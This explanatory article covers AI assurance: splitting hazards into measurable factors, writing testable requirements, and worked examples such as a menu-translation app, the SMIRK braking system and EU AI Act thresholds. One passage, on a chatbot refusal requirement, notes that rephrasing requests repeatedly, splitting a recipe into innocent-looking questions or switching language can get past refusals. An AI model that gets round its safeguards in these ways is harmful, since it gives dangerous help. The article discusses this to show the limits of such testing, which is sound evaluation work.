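# Testable Requirements and Measurable Risk in AI Assurance: Splitting Hazards into Severity and Likelihood

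## Hazard, harm, risk and assurance

AI assurance is the work of building justified confidence that an AI system will do its job without unacceptable risk. It takes most of its vocabulary from safety engineering, which developed around aircraft, weapons, railways and industrial plant, and applies it to systems that learn their behaviour from data. Developers, buyers and regulators rely on assurance when deciding whether to put a system into use and, later, whether to keep it in use.

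Tests supply much of the evidence, but a test result means little until someone has defined failure. The requirement "The system shall be safe" gives a tester nothing to measure. To write a measurable requirement, engineers split a risk into parts: how often the dangerous situation arises, how often the system then produces a wrong output, how often a wrong output hurts someone, and how badly. They then set a limit on one of those parts before running the test, and that limit is the testable safety requirement.

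### One menu, five terms

Take a phone app that translates restaurant menus. Some of its users have food allergies, and its makers have set one safety requirement: the translation must name every allergen that the printed menu names.

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. Here, a diner with a peanut allergy is choosing a dish from a translated menu that might leave out the peanuts. A failure is an output that violates the requirement, such as a translated dish description that omits the word "peanuts". The mishap is the event that causes the harm. In this case, the diner eats the dish and reacts. The harm is the reaction, which could be anything from an itchy mouth to death. Risk combines the severity of that harm with its likelihood.

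Failure and harm can each occur without the other. If the app leaves peanuts out of its translation, but the diner has no peanut allergy or orders the soup instead, the app has failed and nobody is hurt. If the translation is perfect but the kitchen fries everything in peanut oil, which the menu doesn't mention, a diner with the allergy could end up in hospital even though the app met its requirement. Testing against that requirement would not reveal the peanut oil, because the requirement doesn't cover ingredients the menu leaves out.

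To avoid this confusion, *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (Arnold Engineering Development Complex, 2026), the safety rules of a US Air Force test centre, requires analysts to assess the risk of the hazard, not of the failure. They must also state an exposure period for every probability, in hours, events or years of service, because the number has no meaning without one. For example, a probability of one in ten thousand per menu is very different from one in ten thousand per year.

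Most of these definitions go back to MIL-STD-882E, the US military's safety standard, published as the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). It defines a mishap by listing the outcomes that count: unintentional death, injury, occupational illness, and damage to equipment, property or the environment. That list fits weapons better than it fits software such as hiring tools. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the same department, replaces the list with the word "harm", defined as an undesirable impact on individuals, property, the environment, society or mission outcomes. Under this definition, an unfair rejection of a job applicant can count. The framework keeps the military definition of risk unchanged. Neither text defines failure, which engineers commonly take to mean a violation of a stated requirement.

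People in the field use these terms differently. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call something a hazard only if its risk of leading to harm is unacceptably high, so their definition already includes a judgement about risk. Kapusta and colleagues point out that security specialists talk about threats and exploits where safety engineers talk about hazards and mishaps. A team that mixes these vocabularies can easily overlook its disagreements.

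### Assurance claims and assurance cases

Kapusta and colleagues define assurance as the grounds for sufficient confidence in a system. Under this definition, assurance consists of evidence and reasoning, so a developer's confidence alone does not count. An assurance claim is a statement in which the system's stakeholders must have sufficient confidence. The top-level claim for every system is that, within its defined scope, it will "achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks" throughout its lifecycle.

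The qualifiers in that sentence determine what the claim covers. "Within its defined scope" means that if the makers of the menu app claim only that it handles printed menus, they have promised nothing about a handwritten blackboard. "Unacceptable" is needed because no system is free of risk, so somebody has to decide how much is too much. "Throughout its lifecycle" means the claim may stop holding, for instance when the developers retrain the model or when users start photographing a kind of menu the app has not processed before.

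An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim is true. Bloomfield and Rushby describe it as a hierarchy in which subclaims support a parent claim and evidence supports the claims at the bottom. For the menu app, the top-level claim might depend on a subclaim that allergic diners face an acceptable risk. That subclaim would depend on the claims that the app rarely drops a listed allergen and that diners see and heed a prompt to ask the kitchen. A test on several thousand menus would support the claim about dropped allergens. If a reviewer found that every menu in the test came from one city, they could trace which claims were now less well supported.

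Kapusta and colleagues propose a process with three phases, and developers often move back and forth between them. Developers first prepare by writing down the claims, the evidence each one needs and the method for approving the case. They then establish assurance by assessing the system, fixing the problems they find and assessing it again, until the stakeholders accept the top-level case. The system is "assured" only at that point. Developers then maintain assurance by monitoring the system in operation and reassessing it at regular intervals and after major changes.

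One reason for putting everything into a single case is that separate reviews miss weaknesses that fall outside the scope of each. A safety board may confirm that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable without realising that doctored sensor input could make the robot move dangerously. A penetration-testing team may miss the same weakness because it looks only for familiar software holes, so the robot passes both reviews with the weakness still in place.

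The framework deliberately sets no acceptable level of performance or risk and prescribes no method for assessing either, because it has to work with many existing standards. A programme could therefore complete every step with subclaims too vague for any test to contradict, so the quality of the case depends heavily on how well the underlying requirements are written.

### Why software got levels of rigour

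Older safety practice had an established way to quantify such claims, at least for hardware. Valves wear out, and manufacturers who fit the same valve in thousands of machines can count the breakdowns and quote a failure rate. Aviation regulators used similar records. In its 1988 circular *AC 25.1309-1A*, the US Federal Aviation Administration traces its numerical probability criteria to historical data on accidents and hazardous incidents. The encyclopedia article *AC 25.1309-1* gives two of the limits now in use. A "major" failure condition must have an average probability below 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, and a "catastrophic" one below 10⁻⁹.

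Software fails because of design mistakes, not wear. A mistake can go unnoticed until the program receives an input that triggers it. Once engineers find and fix it, the old version's record is a poor guide to the new one. The Department of Defense concluded that the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine and "cannot be based on historical data", because software is generally specific to its application.

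Testing does not supply the missing evidence when the target failure rate is very low, as Bloomfield and Rushby show. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has about an even chance of running another *n* hours without failing. To support a rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, testers would need roughly 10⁹ failure-free hours, or about 115,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need more than a century.

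Safety engineers came to judge software by how carefully people had built it instead of how often it fails. In aviation, they assign a development assurance level, from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E, for functions with no effect on safety. Airbus stated the principle in a comment printed in *Appendix 1 to ED Decision 2017/015/R* (2017), from the European aviation regulator EASA, saying that the development effort should match the severity of the failure conditions to which an item contributes. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) lists the main standards engineers follow, including ARP4754 for developing aircraft and their systems and DO-178 for software. The aircraft function still has a numerical limit, and hardware failure rates count towards it. For software, engineers use evidence that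 its developers met the objectives for its level, which does not represent a probability of failure.

MIL-STD-882E also accounts for how much control the software has. Analysts place each software function in one of five control categories, then combine that category with the severity of the worst harm to get a criticality index from 1 to 5.

| Software control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
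|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: acts with no chance for anyone to detect an error and step in safely | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: acts, but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant: needs another party to complete the command, with independent backups | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential: informs an operator's decisions | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
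| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines the required work, which the standard calls level-of-rigour tasks. At index 1, the developers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. At index 2 they may omit the code analysis, and at index 3 the design analysis as well. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires none of these tasks. If the developers skip the tasks at index 1, the programme must record the software's contribution to risk as high, and a manager must either pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of a high risk. The Department of Defense states explicitly that the table does not assess risk, although it resembles a risk matrix.

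The menu app is hard to classify. The diner makes the decision, which suggests "influential", but a diner who cannot read the menu cannot catch an omission, which pushes the app up towards "semi-autonomous". Because an allergic reaction can kill, choosing "semi-autonomous" changes the index from 3 to 1 and requires two more kinds of analysis. A speaker at a 2018 conference of the NDIA, a US defence industry association, proposed checking such judgements with a fault tree, a diagram that combines the probabilities of component failures into the probability of an accident. The analyst sets the software's failure probability to 1 and checks the resulting probability of an accident. If the accident remains unlikely, other barriers are preventing it. If it becomes nearly certain, the software has too much control for a low category.

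Rigorous development can indirectly support a claim about probability. Suppose it leaves engineers 95% confident that a system contains no dangerous faults. Bloomfield and Rushby report that *n* hours of failure-free testing then justify expecting about 10*n* more, because the argument no longer rests on testing alone. If a small fleet accumulates 10⁵ hours in its first year of service, 10⁴ hours of testing are enough, and that year's experience then helps to justify the next year of service.

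This scheme is still in force. Arnold Engineering Development Complex uses the same five control categories, relabelled A to E, in its rules of May 2026. It is stricter with software than with other hazards. A risk that the military standard rates "serious" is "medium" in the centre's general matrix but "high" in its software matrix. The rules cite MIL-STD-882E with Change 1, a 2023 amendment, and GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists that text as active and most current. No successor seems to have come out. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a Pentagon working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard, and that the Air Force would prepare an 882F only if the group recommended a revision and a standards council approved it. Another option was to replace the standard with a non-government one.

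### Why machine learning reopens the question

One gap is that MIL-STD-882E contained no guidance on AI or machine learning, as a speaker at a 2023 NDIA conference noted. Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards (2021), in *Functional Hazard Analysis (FHA) and Subsystem Hazard Analysis (SSHA)*, had already listed questions that the US Navy's ordnance safety office wanted answered, including what it means to analyse the design or code of a neural network when even its developer has a limited understanding of how it works. The network's code is mostly generic arithmetic. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights adjusted during training, so a reviewer could read every line of code without learning how the app treats peanuts.

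Machine learning takes away much of what rigour used to provide, but it also weakens the old objection to counting failures. Nagy and colleagues define an AI function partly as one that its developers build from a sample of a larger population. Testers can draw a fresh sample from that population and count the errors. In principle they could do this with conventional software too, but well-built flight software fails so rarely that the count would be zero, and engineers would treat any failure they did find as a bug to remove. If a model misreads one menu in two hundred, testing will reveal it within an afternoon, and nobody can fix it by correcting a line of code. Some rate of error is normal for a trained model, so Nagy and colleagues want expectations of an AI system to state a likelihood of success, much as one would for a trained person.

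That likelihood holds only for the population the testers sampled. Kapusta and colleagues warn that adequate test data may be infeasible to collect, and that inputs drift once a system is in use. Counting failures also cannot establish a likelihood anywhere near as low as 10⁻⁹. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that learned components qualify for the tenfold credit given for careful development, because nobody can articulate and verify why they behave well. They prefer to trust the model as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards that engineers can assure by conventional means. They concede that this is hard when the guard itself needs machine learning to perceive its surroundings, as in a self-driving car.

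It can also be hard to decide what counts as a failure. Conventional verification compares a program with a written specification. For a trained model, part of the specification exists only in the training examples, which here are thousands of menus, each paired with a translation that an annotator thought correct. Suppose a menu offers satay, a dish that usually comes with peanut sauce, but does not mention peanuts. One annotator adds a warning, another translates the word without adding one, and nobody records a policy. The model learns a mix of the two. A tester who wants an error rate must decide, before seeing the app's output, whether a satay without a warning is a failure.

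## What makes an assurance requirement testable

The makers of the menu app have to decide six things, including whether the satay counts as a failure. Their current requirement, that the translation must name every allergen on the printed menu, leaves almost all of them open. Taken literally, the requirement doesn't allow a single omission, so any realistic model will eventually violate it, and no finite test could show that a model meets it.

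A requirement is testable if a feasible test exists whose result, by a rule fixed beforehand, shows the requirement met, violated or undecided. For the menu app it might read like this:

> The app shall omit no more than 1 in 1,000 of the allergens named on printed French menus when it works from diners' photographs. The team shall show this with 95% confidence on 5,000 menus collected after training ended. Two translators shall list the allergens on each menu, and a third shall settle disagreements. The app passes if the upper confidence bound on the omission rate is below the limit, and fails if the lower bound is above it. Otherwise the result is undecided and the app stays off sale.

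### The six parts

The test measures the share of printed allergens that the app omits. If it measured accuracy per dish instead, a useless app could score well. For example, if one dish in fifty contains peanuts, an app that never outputs "peanuts" is still right about peanuts for 98% of dishes.

The requirement specifies the operating conditions, which are printed French menus photographed by diners. If it left them out, the team could test on flat scans in good light and present the results as evidence that the system works in candlelit restaurants. After the first accident, people would argue about whether the claim had covered photos taken by candlelight.

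A requirement needs a threshold, because without one a team can defend any result. If the team finds one omission in 300, it can call that rate low, and there is no documented limit to check the claim against. Ideally, the threshold follows from a safety target for the whole product.

The confidence level limits the chance that an app passes by luck. An app that omits one allergen in fifty would still have about a 13% chance of omitting none in a test of 100. The upper confidence bound is the highest failure rate still compatible with the results at the chosen confidence. After only 100 allergens, that bound would be far above 1 in 1,000, even with no omissions.

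Someone also has to judge each output right or wrong, and how they do so can change the score considerably. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, cite a medical model whose outputs were checked against the majority vote of three retinal specialists. When the researchers instead used labels that the same specialists had settled by adjudication, the same model's measured errors fell by 30%.

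The last part is the decision rule. Without one, a team can keep adding menus until the average looks good, throw out menus that seem unfair, or change the limit to 1 in 500 after seeing the results. The rule also has to attach a consequence to an undecided result, because a team under deadline will otherwise treat it as a pass.

### Requirements that nobody can afford to test

Some requirements, such as the aviation limit for catastrophic failures, have a precise number and a clear unit but are still impractical to test.

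In US defence programmes, test engineers have traditionally checked that each requirement is testable in principle. For AI systems, they must also check that the programme can afford the tests. A small change in conditions can cause a large change in a model's output, so a good result in one condition is weak evidence about similar conditions, and testers have to sample more densely.

The amount of testing grows quickly as a requirement covers more conditions. Suppose the makers of the menu app want their limit to hold separately for every combination of ten languages, twenty cuisines, five light levels and four phone cameras. Each of the 4,000 combinations would need about 3,000 allergens translated without an omission, so the team would have to label 12 million. They could pool the combinations and accept that they know little about any single one, or they could sell the app in fewer places.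 Either choice changes the requirement, so it helps to involve a tester when writing it.

Requirements that compare a system with a person are often too vague to test. For example, "names allergens as well as a human waiter" doesn't specify whether the benchmark is the average waiter or the best one, or whether it covers ordinary menus or only hard ones. Waiters also differ from each other, and the same waiter may do better at lunch than at midnight, so the team would have to measure waiters separately to establish the benchmark.

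Policy can be even vaguer. The Pentagon requires that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise an appropriate level of human judgement over the use of force. To test that, someone must first turn it into a hypothesis, for example that an operator under heavy workload can cancel an attack within five seconds in 99% of trials. Most of the disagreement about the policy would then be about whether five seconds is the right limit.

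### Requirements hidden in the training data

In a report for Britain's defence laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) call constructing testable requirements for machine learning "problematic". They argue that it may be impossible to show with 100% certainty that a model meets even a simple, precise requirement. They recommend defining an acceptable threshold as clearly as possible and fully justifying any shortfall. This takes expertise in both machine learning and risk management, because someone has to translate a model's statistical scores into statements about risk.

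They also treat the training data as part of a model's requirements, so a wrongly labelled menu is a mistake in the requirements. Engineers can usually trace a conventional requirement to the part of the design that implements it. With a neural network, they may be able to trace it only to the whole network or to a broad set of training data.

Hawkins and colleagues understand why developers like to leave requirements implicit in the data, which saves them from spelling everything out. This is a problem for rare events, which include most accidents. If only three menus in the training set mention lupin, a legume that can cause severe reactions, the data specify almost nothing about lupin, but the developers still have to control the risk.

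Sometimes nobody can say reliably what the right output is. *Executable Specifications as First-Class Independent Verification and Validation Artifacts* (2026), a paper on checking quantum and machine-learning software, lists metamorphic testing among the ways to get evidence in such cases. The tester changes an input in a way that should not matter and compares the two outputs. For example, two photographs of the same menu, one slightly tilted, should produce the same list of allergens. If the lists differ, at least one is wrong, but matching lists could both be wrong, so the method finds failures without giving a failure rate.

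AMLAS, a method that Hawkins and colleagues developed at the University of York, addresses these problems by splitting the writing of requirements into two steps. Safety engineers first decide what the learned component must do for the system to be safe, without mentioning any machine-learning metric. One example requires the component to identify pedestrians on or close to a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres from the crossing. Developers then translate this into features they can measure on a model, because nobody can measure risk on a model directly. "Correct position" becomes an error of at most five pixels, and "identify" becomes an accuracy of at least 0.93.

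The method always calls for both performance and robustness requirements. Performance means quantitative scores such as accuracy. Robustness means the model still performs well on inputs that resemble but differ from its training data, such as a flooded road or the signal from a failing sensor. To find robustness requirements, Hawkins and colleagues suggest listing the ways inputs can vary.

They also warn that a simple accuracy score counts every mistake equally, even though a car that reads a 40 mph sign as 70 is more dangerous than one that reads it as 30. They add that developers who rely on a single score are likely to get a system that meets it but behaves badly in some other way.

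AMLAS is weakest in its robustness examples. One of them requires the component to identify a person "irrespective of their pose" but gives no number, so the requirement is incomplete by the six-part standard.

### A braking system with published numbers

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS from start to finish to SMIRK, an emergency braking system, and publishes the results. SMIRK exists only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle. When its radar detects an object less than four seconds from impact, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A filter then rejects images unlike the training data.

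The team wrote its requirements around two opposite hazards. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, that person may die, although the driver can still brake. SMIRK may also brake for a traffic cone, an error the team calls ghost braking. The driver has no chance to counteract it, and it can be fatal too.

The operating conditions are deliberately narrow. They cover single-lane rural roads in clear daylight, with clean sensors, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at constant speed. Engineers who had not helped develop the model tested it on 208,884 simulated images that the developers had never used. The table gives the four requirements that limit detection errors.

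| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found, as a share of images within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed, as a share of images within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

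Two more requirements cover position and speed. The largest position error was 12.8 cm, against a limit of 50 cm. The slowest image took 52 milliseconds to process, about half the time allowed. The team concluded that SMIRK with its filter met every requirement.

I̶n̶ the fourth row, that conclusion depends on which limit applies.

The requirement is that 99% of sequences contain no more than one miss, but the results table in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* allows 3% of them to contain two or more. The measured rate of 2.3% passes under the table's limit but fails under the requirement, which allows only 1%. The discrepancy may be only a slip.

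The first row shows that "accuracy" can be ambiguous. The team divided the number of pedestrians found by the total number of images, including nearly 6,000 with no pedestrian in them. The score with the filter is 98% if only the images that contained a pedestrian are counted. Here the ambiguity made the system look worse than it was, but another ambiguity could just as easily have made it look better.

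The robustness requirements have the same gap as AMLAS. One requires the component to perform as required in all situations within the operating conditions. The detector with its filter missed the pedestrian in 226 of the 1,031 cases (22%) where the pedestrian was partly outside the camera's view. The team recorded this weakness in its log of erroneous behaviour. But the requirement's wording leaves open whether the 7% limit applies to every situation, in which case SMIRK fails here, or only on average, in which case it passes.

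None of these requirements states a confidence level. The omission matters even with so many images, because the simulator recorded the same walking figures ten times a second, so many of the images are near-copies and provide less evidence than their number suggests. The 93% comes from the worked example in AMLAS. The team checked that it was achievable and tried it out in system tests, but did not derive it from a tolerable number of deaths.

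### Fixing the numbers in law and in software

European Union law will soon require providers of high-risk AI systems to set the criteria for a test before running it. High-risk systems include much hiring software and many medical devices. Article 9(8) of the AI Act, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose. Providers must do this testing before they put the system on the market.

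The duty does not apply yet because an amending regulation postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The EU published the regulation on 24 July 2026, as the law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards on how to comply.

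Those standards must supply many details that Article 9 leaves out. The article sets no numerical threshold or confidence level and provides no method for judging outputs. A provider who chose a limit of 60% accuracy in advance would satisfy the words "prior defined", and a regulator would have to argue that 60% did not suit the purpose. The article also requires that the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after safeguards, be "judged to be acceptable", but does not specify who makes that judgment.

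Writing a threshold down early helps only if somebody later compares it with the test results. *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (Arief, Khatim and colleagues, 2026) observes that most teams maintain the link between requirements and test results by hand, if at all. The paper proposes VNVSPEC, an open-source tool that stores requirements as structured data and attaches test results to them.

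The VNVSPEC example is a service that diagnoses medical images. The user requires that the service not return a diagnosis when the image quality is outside the operating conditions. The team turns this into a metric and a threshold by requiring the service to abstain whenever a network gives the image a blur score above 0.35. A test then runs on blurred images, and VNVSPEC records the result as pass, fail or inconclusive. Under its default policy, one failure makes the whole report a fail, and one inconclusive or missing result keeps it from passing. In the example, the report stays inconclusive even after the blur test passes, because nobody has tested the user's original requirement. This default is sensible because image quality can be poor for reasons other than blur.

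VNVSPEC can also record mathematical proofs. A program called CROWN can sometimes prove that a network's output stays within bounds for every small change to an image, which no number of samples could establish. If CROWN finds no proof, VNVSPEC records "inconclusive", because the output may still stay within bounds. These proofs are narrow, however, and Bloomfield and colleagues concluded that this kind of guarantee added little confidence for uses such as autonomous vehicles.

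VNVSPEC includes a checker that detects badly worded requirements by matching patterns in the wording, without access to the meaning. Arief and colleagues tested it by planting defects in 36 requirements. It caught every missing acceptance criterion and every escape clause containing "as appropriate", a phrase on its list. When they added "fast and user-friendly", it raised a warning in 17 cases, but only because of the word "and". It caught none of the cases in which they added a second demand to a requirement.

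VNVSPEC's verdicts are limited in a similar way. The tool takes pass or fail from the test itself, so a test with a 3% limit could register a pass for a requirement that allows 1%, as in SMIRK's fourth row. Unless the team supplies its own logic, the tool's ready-made connectors for two popular machine-learning libraries record a pass without evaluating the acceptance criteria. Old results never expire. Arief and colleagues disclose these limitations and have no independent users to report on yet. For now, the tool is mainly useful for putting the requirement and the evidence in one place, where a reviewer can notice any mismatch.

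### Three vague requirements, rewritten

"The app shall be robust to poor photographs" is the sort of sentence that survives many meetings. A testable version could be:

> In each of four lighting bands, from candlelight to daylight, the app shall omit no more than 1 in 500 of the allergens printed on menus photographed at a tilt of up to 30 degrees. The team shall show this separately for each band, with 95% confidence, using the labelling and decision rule of the main requirement.

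The words "separately for each band" avoid the ambiguity in SMIRK's robustness requirement. The rewritten requirement still doesn't cover wine stains, cracked lenses or handwriting. It also allows omissions to cluster. A model that always misses one unusual word for peanut could stay under the limit, and a diner in the region that uses that word would face the error repeatedly.

"The app shall be fair" needs a decision about who might be treated unfairly. One candidate is people who read the translation in a less common language:

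> On the same 5,000 menus, the omission rate in each of the ten output languages shall be no more than 0.05 percentage points above the rate in English, with 95% confidence. The limit of 1 in 1,000 shall also hold in every language.

Without the second sentence, a team could close the gap by making the English version worse. The requirement does not cover blind users, who may never see a badly placed warning, or false alarms, which could be far more common in Bengali than in English. It is also based on the assumption that equal error rates are fair, though a group with more allergies would suffer more harm at the same rate.

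A fairness requirement can apply to the data instead of the outputs, and data are easier to count. Hawkins and colleagues recommend such a requirement for a kidney-failure model whose training data came 93.6% from male patients. SMIRK had one too, and its team added female pedestrians to the data to prevent a gender bias. The test set then contained nearly equal numbers of images of men and women. Without the filter, the detector missed 54 men and 74 women. With the filter, it missed 2,600 men and 87 women. Both rates are below the general 7% limit, so the difference violated no numerical requirement. A balanced data set may well be necessary for fairness, but detecting this difference would have required a limit on the outputs.

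The hardest of the three is "the chatbot shall refuse dangerous requests". One narrow version:

> Chemists shall write 5,000 requests for help with making toxic gases, based on a written list of forbidden assistance. The developers shall not see the requests before the test. Two other chemists shall judge whether each answer gives usable help. The chatbot shall give usable help in no more than 1 in 1,000 cases, with 95% confidence. It shall refuse no more than 2% of a separate set of ordinary chemistry questions.

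Without the last sentence, a chatbot that refused everything would pass. The rewriting mainly leaves out persistence. Someone who wants the recipe can rephrase the request until something works. If each attempt had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of success, a script that tried 1,000 phrasings would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A user could also split the recipe into innocent-looking questions, or ask in a language the chemists did not use. The test also counts a vague hint and a complete recipe as one failure each.

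### When the measure replaces the property

These omissions illustrate a general objection to testable requirements. People care whether diners get hurt, but the requirement limits something else that can be counted. A team whose launch date depends on the count will improve the count, even if diners are no safer. Economists call this Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. For example, the menu app could reach zero omissions by printing "may contain nuts, milk, eggs, fish and gluten" under every dish, but diners would soon learn to ignore the warning, and the app would be more dangerous than before.

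SMIRK is a milder case with real numbers. Without the filter, the detector made 330 false detections within 80 metres, which exceeded the limit. Roughly half were pyramids, for which braking would be a hazard. The other half were children whom the detector had found but outlined too loosely to count as valid detections. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* acknowledges that braking for those children would have been correct. The filter cut false detections to 23 and rejected every pyramid, but it also raised the number of missed pedestrians within 80 metres from 210 to 2,972. Whether that was a good trade depends on how a missed image affects braking, which neither count measures.

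The usual answer is that a proxy needs a validity argument separate from its test results. *Executable Specifications as First-Class Independent Verification and Validation Artifacts* argues that a checkable condition can still encode the wrong behaviour, so a specification needs a credible source of intent as well as a test. AMLAS requires this validation. Either domain experts review whether the model's requirements would deliver safe operation, or engineers simulate a system that meets the requirements and observe how it behaves.

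SMIRK's developers simulated the complete system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, chosen to cover every pair of conditions among 2,430 possible combinations. SMIRK began braking at the first possible moment every time, so the filter's extra misses did no visible harm there, which gives some support for the trade-off. But even with perfect detection, the car hit the pedestrian twice. In one of the collisions, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second. This left too little distance to brake, and the car had barely slowed when it struck.

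The reply is correct, then, but it requires more work than many teams will do, and the work has to be repeated. An argument that low omission rates protect diners may hold for an app built in good faith but fail for a version that prints warnings under every dish. A second limit, on false warnings, would rule out that version. To catch tricks nobody has thought of, the team has to keep checking the proxy against what happens to people, which means knowing how many allergic diners use the app, how many of them notice a warning, and how many eat the dish anyway.

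## How a hazard is split into factors that can be measured

The makers of the menu app would struggle to get those counts because they never see the diners. A hospital keeps better records. In an invented example, a hospital uses a language model to draft the list of medicines each patient should take after going home, and a member of staff checks every draft. The model writes 200,000 lists a year, and 1 in 1,000 contains a drug that is dangerous for that patient. Staff miss 5% of these errors, and 10% of the missed errors cause serious harm. The model therefore makes 200 dangerous errors a year, 10 of them reach patients, and one patient suffers serious harm.

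The numbers are made up, but the calculation is general:

> expected harm per year = exposures per year × P(failure) × P(harm given failure) × average severity given harm

"Expected" means the average over many such years, and P stands for probability. In the example, the probability of harm given a failure is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%. The severity is 1 because the hospital counts each serious harm as one.

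### Deriving the equation

Consider a single list. Let F be the event that the draft contains a dangerous drug, H the event that this error harms the patient despite the staff check, and S the severity of that harm. The loss from the list is S if F and H both happen, and zero otherwise. The average loss is therefore the probability that both happen, multiplied by the average of S in the cases where they do. The probability of both is P(F) × P(H | F), where the vertical bar means "given". This gives:

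> average loss per list = P(F) × P(H | F) × average of S when F and H have both happened

Adding this up over all the lists in a year gives the annual figure. This step doesn't assume that errors are independent, because averages add up even when events are linked. If one faulty update spoiled a thousand lists on the same day, the average would still be right, but the hospital might go four years without a serious harm and then have five in a week.

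*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a specification for connecting test evidence to deployment decisions, states the equation in this form. One independent researcher wrote the specification, and nobody has yet tested whether it improves those decisions. Every factor is conditional on the whole configured system, meaning the model and its prompts, tools, permissions, safeguards and setting. If the hospital changes the prompt, it may need new evidence for several factors, even though the model is the same.

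| Factor | Condition | Unit | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposures | The system is in its intended use | Lists per year | Usage logs, discharge records | 200,000 |
| P(failure) | One list, from the hospital's real mix of patients | Probability per list | Tests on a representative sample | 1 in 1,000 |
| P(harm given failure) | The draft contains a dangerous drug, and staff are working as usual | Probability per failure | Planted errors, follow-up of missed errors | 5% × 10% |
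| Average severity | The error has harmed someone | Amount of harm per harmful error | Clinical records, injury data | 1 serious harm |

The last factor needs a quantity that can be averaged, such as days in hospital. When severity is given only in categories, Srivastava uses the probability that the harm reaches a stated level, such as "serious" in the example.

The probability of harm given a failure is hard to observe in normal operation because errors that staff miss are not logged. Srivastava would measure it by planting known errors among real drafts at a realistic workload. The test must also count how often staff reject correct drafts, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. Very fast approvals are a sign of rubber-stamping. Testers can measure how much a check contributes by running the same planted errors with and without it. In one of Srivastava's invented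 examples, harm follows in 12 of 40 trials without the safeguard and 1 of 80 with it. The observed rate falls by a factor of 24, but there are so few trials that a cautious reading of both confidence intervals supports a reduction only to about 41% of the rate without the safeguard.

A single accident is poor evidence for most of these factors. It shows how severe a failure can be, but gives almost no information about how often to expect one. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes after installing faulty software. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) sets that loss equal to P(failure) × 0.9 × $500 million and concludes that the installation had about a 98% chance of failing. But the formula gives the average loss per installation, and $440 million is what the firm lost on one day. If only one installation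 in a thousand went wrong, the formula would give an expected loss of $450,000 per installation, and the firm could still have lost $440 million that day.

### Choosing the unit

The risk in the hospital can be stated as a 1 in 200,000 chance of serious harm per list or as one serious harm per year. The first figure sounds much safer. If a thousand hospitals of the same size bought the system, the risk per list would stay the same, but about a thousand patients a year would suffer serious harm.

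Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, note that "probability" in the Act's definition of risk is ambiguous until someone specifies the event it refers to, and that EU institutions have published no method for the calculation. They warn of "risk hacking", in which providers left to choose their own method pick one that puts their system in a lower risk class. A provider could easily do this by reporting a rate per request when the public cares about harms per year.

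The unit also matters for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives the probability of at least one harmful action in a task of T steps as 1 − (1 − h)^T, where h is the probability of a harmful action at each step. If h is 1 in 1,000, the probability is 9.5% for a task of 100 steps and 18.1% for a task of 200. The paper wrongly describes this growth as faster than proportional. Doubling the number of steps less than doubles the probability. The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to be harmful and independent of the others, which is doubtful for an agent that builds on its own earlier mistakes.

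### Two ways to meet a target

Suppose the hospital decides to accept one serious harm every five years, or 0.2 a year. It currently expects one a year, so the product of the factors has to fall to a fifth of its current value.

The developers could cut dangerous errors to 1 in 5,000 lists. That would leave 40 errors a year, of which staff would miss two, causing 0.2 serious harms. Alternatively, the hospital could cut the share of errors that staff miss from 5% to 1%. The model would still make 200 errors, but only two would reach patients, with the same result. Smaller improvements to both rates, with errors in 1 in 2,500 lists and staff missing 2.5% of them, would also let two errors through.

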